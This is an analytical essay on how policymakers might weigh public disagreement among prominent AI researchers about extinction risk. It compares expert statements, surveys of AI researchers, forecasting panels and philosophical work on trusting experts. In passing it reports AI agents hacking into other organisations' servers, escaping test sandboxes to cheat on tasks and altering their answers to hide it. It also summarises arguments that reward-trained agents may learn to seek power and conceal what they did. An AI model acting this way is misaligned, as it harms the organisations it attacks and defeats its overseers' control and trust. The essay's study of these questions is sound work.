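# How policymakers should weigh public disagreement among eminent experts on AI risk

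## The public split over AI risk and what it asks of policymakers

Researchers who helped invent modern artificial intelligence (AI) disagree publicly about whether it could lead to human extinction. Some put the chance at one in ten or higher, while others with the same prizes and comparable careers think it is negligible. The disagreement matters for policy because governments must decide whether to license, slow, insure or leave alone the companies that build the most capable systems, and most of the people making that decision cannot judge the technical arguments themselves.

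Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. A series of incidents brought that concern before the UN Security Council in September 2026. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into other organisations during testing. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Veiga (2026) reviewed the argument for the Associated Press that month in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* and found no widely accepted estimate of how soon a catastrophe might come, and no consensus on how likely one is.

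### The statements of autumn 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the "godfather of AI", gives AI a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity over the next few decades. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a September podcast with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

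Hinton's reply is odd, since he declined to forecast and then reasoned from a percentage. The fairest reading is probably that he meant the risk is large enough for a sensible person to change plans. The bus comparison doesn't need a more precise figure and would work about as well at 5%. It does assume that staying off the bus means giving up little, which people who oppose slowing AI down dispute. Anyone who treats the figure as a measurement should know that Hinton has given others. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who expect extinction if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, quote him in *The Problem* at 10% over 20 years on one occasion and at "more than 50%" in April 2024.

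*‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes Huang as giving AI doomsday "a 0% chance".

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of the company AMI Labs, is about as dismissive, though the best-known version of his view is slightly inaccurate. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) combines two remarks from an interview in *Fortune* in its headline. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents with rogue agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own over many steps, and that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The difference matters little here, but a briefing note that copied the headline would misquote him.

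On the other side, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal told AFP in mid-September that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). A week later he addressed the Security Council. In October, he wrote in an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." This is a judgement about what people should tolerate, not an estimate of the risk, so somebody who thought the risk tiny could endorse it.

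Paul Christiano has given the most explicit numbers. He invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he called an AI takeover a high risk within three years, and then said on a podcast that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported the remark under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano did cite developments that had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. But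 the remark alone does not show that his estimate had more than doubled, because his earlier figure of 4% was already closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%. It is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

### The reasons each side gives

Christiano warns that companies may soon automate AI research itself. Each improvement would then yield better automated researchers, who would make the next improvement faster. He thinks this loop could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within months of full automation. He also warns that developers train their agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done when that earns more reward. If people build superintelligence that way, Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently, after which "most people could die". Bengio relies more on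 what has already happened. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, against instructions, and had altered their answers to hide it, and that their makers had offered no convincing technical solution.

LeCun attributes the same incidents to bad engineering. He told Forlini that the agents did what their operators asked and that the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to hold them) were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul on 12 October, he argued that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, and is not clever enough to control humanity (Park 2026, in the Korean report *AI rule over humanity is science fiction*). He added that no all-powerful system will appear overnight, because progress comes gradually across many areas,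 and that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. Huang objects more to the method behind the warnings. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he argued that predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years are irresponsible and lack a scientific basis. In *Enough predictions* (Scribner 2026), he called them hurtful.

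Other experts object more to the focus on extinction than to estimates of its likelihood. When Hinton began to warn of extinction in 2023, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, replied that he was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off". O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), who thought talk of extinction harmed practical policy work. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, raised a related concern in an October 2026 interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He described superintelligence as a science-fiction term that is harmless as a side topic but "very, very harmful"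 as the dominant one.

Mitchell's objection is about where attention and political effort go, not where the risk falls between 0% and 20%. A person could fully accept Hinton's figure and still agree with her about the neglect, so officials who class her as a sceptic have misread her.

### How the split became public

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, which trains the many-layered neural networks that current AI depends on. In the spring of 2023 Hinton retired from Google to speak more freely, and told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival was under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". Bengio said that week that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though less gloomy by temperament. He had already joined a call for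 a six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model.

Later in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its brevity made such a broad list of signers possible, but also limits what anyone can infer from their signatures. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so a researcher who put the risk at 1% and another who put it at 50% could both sign. The signatures are good evidence that many senior people thought the danger worth a government's time, but not of how large they thought it was.

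### Terms for describing the disagreement

An *expert* on a question has far more of the relevant evidence and skill than most people. Somebody may be an expert on how neural networks learn but a layman on how states behave in a crisis, and a forecast of extinction draws on both subjects. *Consensus* means agreement among a large majority of the relevant experts on a stated claim, even if a few dissent. Experts can reach consensus on one claim but not on another. For example, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which predates the July incidents, states that current systems showed early signs of some relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable a loss of control. But as Veiga notes, it describes the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk as "unusually ambiguous".

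The percentages in this dispute are degrees of belief. Nobody can run the century a thousand times and count the extinctions, so a person who gives a figure of 10% is stating how strongly they expect the event, given what they know. Christiano gave this warning about his own estimates, which he described as "subjective beliefs" that roughly convey how big he thinks the problem is. He doesn't claim to have a model that yields precise or stable values. Huang is therefore correct that no established science produces Hinton's range, but none produces his own 0% either. Zero is also an unusually strong belief, because someone who sincerely held it could never learn otherwise. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a factor for how well the evidence fits, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. In ordinary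 speech, "0%" generally means "too small to discuss", which is the sensible way to interpret Huang's figure.

The research often uses two kinds of average. If five experts answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the *median*, or middle answer, is 5%, while the *mean*, the sum divided by five, is 13.2% because the one high answer raises it. Surveys of AI researchers tend to produce similarly lopsided answers, so an advocate can pick whichever average suits their case. A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters need not know much about AI, which makes their disagreements with AI specialists informative but also hard to interpret.

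It also helps to distinguish an expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts, which an average conceals. Christiano is expressing uncertainty when he says that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Disagreement is different. The mean estimate is 10% whether two advisers both say 10% or one says 0% and the other 20%. But the advisers who say 0% and 20% hold different views of how the world works, so a minister can ask them what observation would bring them together, while the two who agree may have nothing to tell each other.

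### Why the quick answers fail

Reading the experts' arguments helps policymakers only up to a point. An official can see that LeCun's argument depends on gradual progress and Christiano's on a feedback loop, and still be unable to tell which assumption is sound. Yet the experts want different things from government. Bengio wants licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a requirement that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe before training it. He and Hinton, with about 400 other scientists, have called for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack. LeCun opposes a slowdown. Policymakers will later have to explain their decision to a legislature or an inquiry, even if they decide to grant none of these requests. If they relied on Hinton's judgment, they will need to explain why they trusted him over LeCun.

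Officials cannot settle the matter by following the most eminent expert, because the most eminent experts disagree. Of the three winners of the 2018 prize, two are alarmed about AI risk and one is sceptical. Bengio, one of the alarmed, is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, but Jordan, whom the journal *Science* has described as the most influential computer scientist, is a sceptic. The prize also rewarded discoveries about neural networks, not accurate forecasts. And eminent experts can change their minds. In his October letter, Bengio admits that for a long time he "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought the work unsafe, that he did so out of motivated reasoning, and that the arrival of ChatGPT changed his mind. An official who deferred to him in 2019 and again in 2026 would have reached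 opposite conclusions.

Splitting the difference between experts seems fair, but the result depends mostly on which experts are included and when they were interviewed. The midpoint between Huang's 0% and 15%, the middle of Hinton's current range, is 7.5%. Adding LeCun, at roughly zero, lowers the average to 5%. Using Hinton's April 2024 remark instead of his current range raises the midpoint between him and Huang to more than 25%. Averaging also gives anyone who understands the procedure a reason to exaggerate.

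The figures also describe different things. Hinton's refers to extinction over decades, while Christiano's refer to loss of control over one year or three, meaning that AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Christiano's figures, 4% over one year and 15% over three, imply a yearly risk that rises to nearly 6% in the second and third years, since a steady 4% would accumulate to only about 11.5%. Averaging any of these with Huang's undated "doomsday" would combine answers to separate questions. Compromise can fail in policy too. A containment rule that covered half the frontier developers would burden those firms and, if the danger is real, leave most of it with the others.

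Waiting for agreement is easier to defend, particularly where delay does little harm and better evidence is expected soon. As a general policy, though, it assumes that evidence will bring the experts together, and the incidents of summer 2026 left Hinton and LeCun at least as sure of their opposing views as before. Hinton said that rogue agents communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". LeCun took the same incidents as proof that companies had built poor sandboxes. Waiting also has consequences, because companies keep building AI in the meantime. A government that waits loses little if LeCun is right, but if Christiano is right, about a quarter of the three-year risk he described in September falls within the first twelve months.

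## How surveys measure what the whole field believes

An official who cannot choose between Hinton and LeCun can ask what the thousands of other people who work on AI believe. Public debate is a poor guide to that, because it favours whoever attracts the most attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, and that millions of people learned that researchers put the odds of catastrophe at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". A researcher who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to resign over it, and one who has never considered it won't post about it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not a random sample of the field, and even a random sample of three could mislead. If exactly half of all researchers were alarmed, three picked at random would all be alarmed one time in eight.

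Petitions gather more names but have the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some of their colleagues presumably read the letter and declined to sign, while others never saw it. Without knowing how many were in each group, we can't tell what share of employees agree with the letter. It does show that worry inside the companies goes well beyond a few dissidents.

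A survey can estimate what share of the whole field holds a view. Its organizers have to define the population, contact all of it or a random sample, word the question, account for people who don't answer, and report how widely the answers vary. A choice at any of these steps can change the headline figure severalfold.

### Counting papers and polling scientists

Climate researchers have tried to measure agreement in their politically contested field both by counting what papers conclude and by asking scientists directly. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, published the first well-known count in *Science* in 2004. She searched a database for the phrase "global climate change" and sorted the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 by position. Three quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that human activity was warming the climate. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates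 and took no position, so none of the papers rejected the claim.

John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2013 with 11,944 abstracts and volunteer raters. About a third of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, fewer than 1% rejected it, and two thirds took no position. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position.

David Legates and colleagues replied that only 41 of the abstracts stated explicitly that humans had caused most of the warming. Cook's team had also counted abstracts that merely implied some human contribution. Legates was right that "humans contribute" and "humans cause most of it" are different claims, but his own count is misleading too, because scientists rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept. The economist Richard Tol argued that the raters were inconsistent and the search terms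 unrepresentative, although he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 10,257 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who answered, 82% said yes. Among the 77 respondents who specialised in climate science and published mostly on climate change, 75 (97%) said yes. The higher figure came entirely from defining experts more narrowly. Critics pointed out that 77 is a small group and that "significant" is mild enough for many sceptics to agree.

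Counting papers would work much less well for AI. The climate counts concerned the cause of warming that had already begun and that scientists had measured with thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Predictions of extinction by AI concern systems nobody has built. Most AI papers report a new method or result and have no reason to mention extinction, so the share with no position, which was already two thirds in Cook's sample, would be close to 100%. Researchers who find the idea absurd generally write about something else, so the papers that do discuss it would come mostly from people who think it worth discussing. The papers would also overlap heavily. Ten of them may use the same argument that a superintelligence would seek power, in which case the tenth adds little to the first. Finding out what AI researchers expect therefore requires surveying them.

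### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The best-known survey is now three years old. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It paid respondents $50 each, and 2,778 people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in a journal in 2025.

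The team tried three wordings of its main question about extinction and randomly assigned one to each respondent. In one version, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, they gave the probability of this happening within 100 years. The median was 5% for both. In the third, they gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances might cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any individual's.

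Wording affected dates even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The effect was larger still in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest. One group there gave extinction odds nearly a million times lower after the organisers showed them examples of rare events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she doubts this explains her survey's result. She argues that somebody who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

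The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers accept. He also doubted that many respondents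 were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the FAQ she adds that half the respondents rated everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. She concedes that the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves it unclear how much of their probability respondents gave to literal extinction, and some of their written comments suggest it was a small part.

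Dietterich's point about assumptions does not explain the 5%. The three extinction wordings contain no instruction to assume that such machines will exist, and their medians were no lower than the median for a separate question about outcomes of human-level AI. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Grace herself says readers should treat the numbers as rough estimates, and a 15-minute questionnaire cannot measure the risk of extinction. But the survey did decisively refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes that risk seriously.

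### What the missing answers could hide

Dietterich refused to take the survey because his views on the subject made him dislike its questions, so the results leave out those views. If enough people declined for similar reasons, the survey has *nonresponse bias*, the error that arises when people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't.

The size of the possible error is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of invited people who answered, *p* the share of respondents who hold some view, and *q* the unknown share of non-respondents who hold it. The share in the whole population is

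*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*.

About 14% of those invited completed the 2023 survey, and half of the respondents gave extinction or something similar a probability of 5% or more. The share of the whole population holding that view is therefore about 0.07 + 0.86 × *q*, where *q* is the share of non-respondents who hold it. That share could be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondents hold the view, to 93%, if all of them do. The usual margin of error for a sample of 2,778 is about two percentage points, but it covers only random sampling error and ignores the 86% who never answered. The median is even less certain, since the missing answers could put it anywhere from 0% to 100%.

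Economists call these worst-case bounds, and they are wide for nearly every voluntary survey. Doran and Zimmerman's 82%, with a response rate of 31%, could in principle conceal a true figure anywhere from 25% to 94%. Nobody concludes that the views of earth scientists are a mystery, because other evidence makes the extremes implausible. The same kind of evidence exists for the AI survey, though there is less of it:

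- **The invitation hid the topic.** It described the subject as "the future of AI progress", so most people who ignored it did not know that they were declining to discuss extinction.
- **Few people left once they saw the questions.** Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end. About 15% of the people who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, and extinction did not come up until its third page.
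- **Enthusiasts did not produce the result.** Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Even if every one of them had given 5% or more, removing them would lower the share who did so from 50% to about 44%.
- **Some of the known gaps point the other way.** People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia answered less often than average and gave higher risk figures, so their absence probably lowered the result.

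This evidence is good at ruling out that the survey was packed with worried people, but weaker at ruling out that dismissive people stayed away, because it comes mostly from those who took part. Based on what it calls a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts guesses that opinion might explain 10% of refusals. If that is right, if everyone who refused for this reason would have answered below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share giving 5% or more falls from 50% to about 46%, which would change no policy. If opinion instead explained 50% of refusals, the share would fall to about 29%.

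A minister may only need to know whether the share passes some threshold. Suppose a government would take the risk seriously if at least a fifth of the field gave it a probability of 5% or more. Half of the people who answered did. By the formula, the share for the whole field would fall below a fifth only if fewer than about 15% of the non-respondents held that view. Such a large gap between the two groups is possible but would be surprising, given that the invitation was vague and offered a $50 payment.

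Better evidence would not cost much. Grace suggests paying some people far more than $50. If a survey team picked 200 non-respondents at random and persuaded 160 of them to reply, only 40 answers would still be unknown. The worst-case range for the whole population would shrink from 86 percentage points to about 17, before allowing for sampling error. Recruiting another 2,000 volunteers in the usual way would hardly narrow the range.

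### A survey that asked what worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of them saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies by topic. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

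This finding corrects the exaggerated impression that AI researchers think about extinction all day, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts median. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6% of respondents, which does not mean that the other 89% are unconcerned about it. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. With those included, up to about 8% of researchers named something close to loss of control as a main worry, depending on how many gave more than one of these answers.

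An advantage of open questions is that nobody can accuse the survey team of suggesting extinction to respondents. The UCL figures are the better guide for a minister who wants to know which harms concern researchers, but they don't help estimate the probability of catastrophe.

The UCL survey is also more exposed to nonresponse bias. AI Impacts, a rival, puts the UCL response rate at 4% and found no report of efforts to measure or reduce the bias. At that rate, although 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. Anyone who rejects the AI Impacts result because only 15% responded must also reject the UCL result.

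### Asking specialists

Both of those surveys were designed to cover AI research as a whole. Others have sampled people who study the risks. These respondents know more about the subject, but their answers can't be taken to represent the field.

In an extreme case from February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled the attendees, most of them leaders in AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The lowest answer equals the median among the authors surveyed in 2023. But, as the organisers acknowledged, people rarely attend such a summit unless they already think the danger is serious. The question also did not specify AI as the cause, so the 25% includes whatever risk respondents saw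 from nuclear war or engineered pandemics. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Reporting the result as a 25% chance that AI kills everyone would therefore misstate both the cause and the outcome.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited more widely for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Each needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20%) took part. The others came through a public self-nomination form or professional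 networks, for which a response rate can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than experts in general, and that participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

Each participant divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by late 2030. For "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception, weapons design and self-copying by AI systems, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% if governments and companies add no new safeguards and 12% with "pragmatic" safeguards. For AI misalignment, the category nearest to Christiano's fears, those safeguards lowered the average by 8 percentage points to 9%.

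These numbers, which look far worse than the others, use a broad definition of catastrophe: more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to rights and democracy. A large enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The figures are means, not medians, and after three rounds the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Some press coverage misreported what the figures meant. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, while the summary below it correctly described a 20% chance of catastrophe. Those quantities are unrelated, since every scientist in a group might give a 20% chance, or one in five might be certain and the rest give no chance at all.

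### The panel that forecasts every month

The most useful current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them. The Institute chose the experts for their standing, so they are not a random sample. But the same people answer successive waves of the survey, so readers can track changes in opinion without confusing them with changes in who responded. The questions are also clearly defined, so readers can eventually check who was right.

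The first report misdescribed one of its survey questions. It stated that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the Institute had asked them what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. One expert might be sure that events will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, even though the first is certain that most of the panel will reject the rapid label. Readers noticed the mistake in November 2025, and the Institute rewrote the passage to describe the question it had asked.

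In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts directly estimated the probability of catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, some 800 million, within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel also estimated the risk of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which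 fits the two later dates, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Conditional forecasts like these help officials keep a briefing up to date. The survey wave closed before the July hacking incidents and the mathematical results that Christiano cited in the autumn. An official who thinks those events make rapid progress more likely can give more weight to the rapid-progress figures without waiting for a new survey, though the events may also have changed the experts' views of the risk within each scenario.

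Changing the threshold made a bigger difference than changing the scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. In the same weeks, the same experts gave the larger catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050. A campaigner and an industry lobbyist could therefore both quote the panel truthfully, one as expecting an AI disaster and the other as thinking one very unlikely.

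Wave 10 asked about the benefits of AI. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An official who reads only Wave 9 would miss that the panel associates fast progress with large gains as well as greater danger. In September the Institute was still quoting Wave 9 as the experts' view of catastrophe, next to forecasts by four AI models. The models' median was 6% by 2050, three times the experts' figure, but it doesn't measure what people in the field believe.

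### Reading the figures side by side

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues (2,778 in all) | October 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline, or within 100 years | Median 5% |
| A different random group of the same authors | October 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | No deadline | Median 10% |
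| 3,718 AI researchers | Summer 2024 | Respondent names existential risk as a main worry | Open question | 3.4% of respondents |
| Risk specialists from a panel of 272 | September to November 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| The same specialists | September to November 2025 | The same | Pragmatic safeguards | Mean 12% |
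| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | None | Median 25% |
| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | None | Median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | The same | Slow progress to 2030 | Median 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | The same | Rapid progress to 2030 | Median 1%, 5% and 10% |
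| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | None | Median 62% |

Much of the apparent disagreement in the right-hand column comes from differences recorded in the columns before it. Even where two numbers agree, the agreement may be accidental. Respondents to the 2023 survey and the LEAP experts both arrived at 5%, but the 2023 respondents could include a future in which machines rule and nobody dies, while the LEAP experts could include a disaster that nine in ten people survive. The sharpest real difference between groups is probably between the summit's 25% and everybody else's long-run figures, though the question there also covered causes other than AI.

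Across the different wordings, the typical respondent in surveys that asked for a probability gave neither Huang's 0% nor a figure near certainty. For the most severe outcomes over several decades, the medians in the two broader groups, the authors surveyed in 2023 and the LEAP experts, were mostly between 1% and 10%. An official can fairly tell a minister that serious concern about AI catastrophe is common among researchers, and that most do not expect one. The table does not support a statement such as "scientists put the risk at 5%" unless the outcome and the date are specified.

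Researchers' views on policy are separate from their estimates of the risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of them might think the risk is low but consider even a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity ample reason to slow down, while others may be indifferent to extinction and want to protect jobs. Before quoting the figure, a minister should ask how many researchers received the questionnaire and how many returned it.

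## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Survey estimates of AI risk vary a great deal depending on who counts as an expert. The median risk estimate was 5% among authors at the leading AI venues and 25% among guests at a summit on existential risk, though the two questions were not identical. How an official briefs a minister will depend heavily on whether they think the guests understand the danger best or came because they were already frightened.

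### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts enough to test the experts against. Much of what the experts say is also *esoteric*, Goldman's term for claims an outsider cannot check. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the two (including degrees and prizes), the experts' interests, and their track records.

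In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) replies that it takes expertise to apply Goldman's tests well. In long-running disputes, both sides have good credentials and each accuses the other of bias. A novice would need to know how a field works to tell whether its scientists agree because of the evidence or because they follow one another. Levy thinks that people mostly use the tests to extend trust they already have, and that a test simple enough to settle a dispute would usually have settled it by now.

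However, legislators are in a stronger position than most novices. Goldman points out that a juror can't collect the track records of expert witnesses, but a legislature can pay someone to do it. It can also summon witnesses, demand documents and require people to declare their shareholdings.

A committee could put Christiano's feedback loop to LeCun, put LeCun's case for gradual progress to Christiano, and see whether each has a relevant answer. Goldman treats doing well in such an exchange as a sign of deeper knowledge, but admits that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy expects skilled debaters to outperform real experts who lack that skill. The exchange would therefore be more useful for identifying a witness who had never considered the other side than for choosing between two witnesses who had.

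Prizes and agreement among experts are less useful for judging expertise on AI risk, because prizewinners disagree and the surveys show no consensus on the size of the risk. Experts' interests are easy to discover, but experts on every side have them.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can predict it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether they were right. Nobody will be able to check a prediction of human extinction in that way. A committee can still ask witnesses what they predicted, and when, about smaller matters such as whether AI agents would break out of test environments. A good record would count in a witness's favour, though skill at predicting such things may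 not carry over to extinction.

### When experts leave their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefit. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) uses Pauling as an example of trespassing, in which an expert in one field judges a question in another without the relevant evidence or skills.

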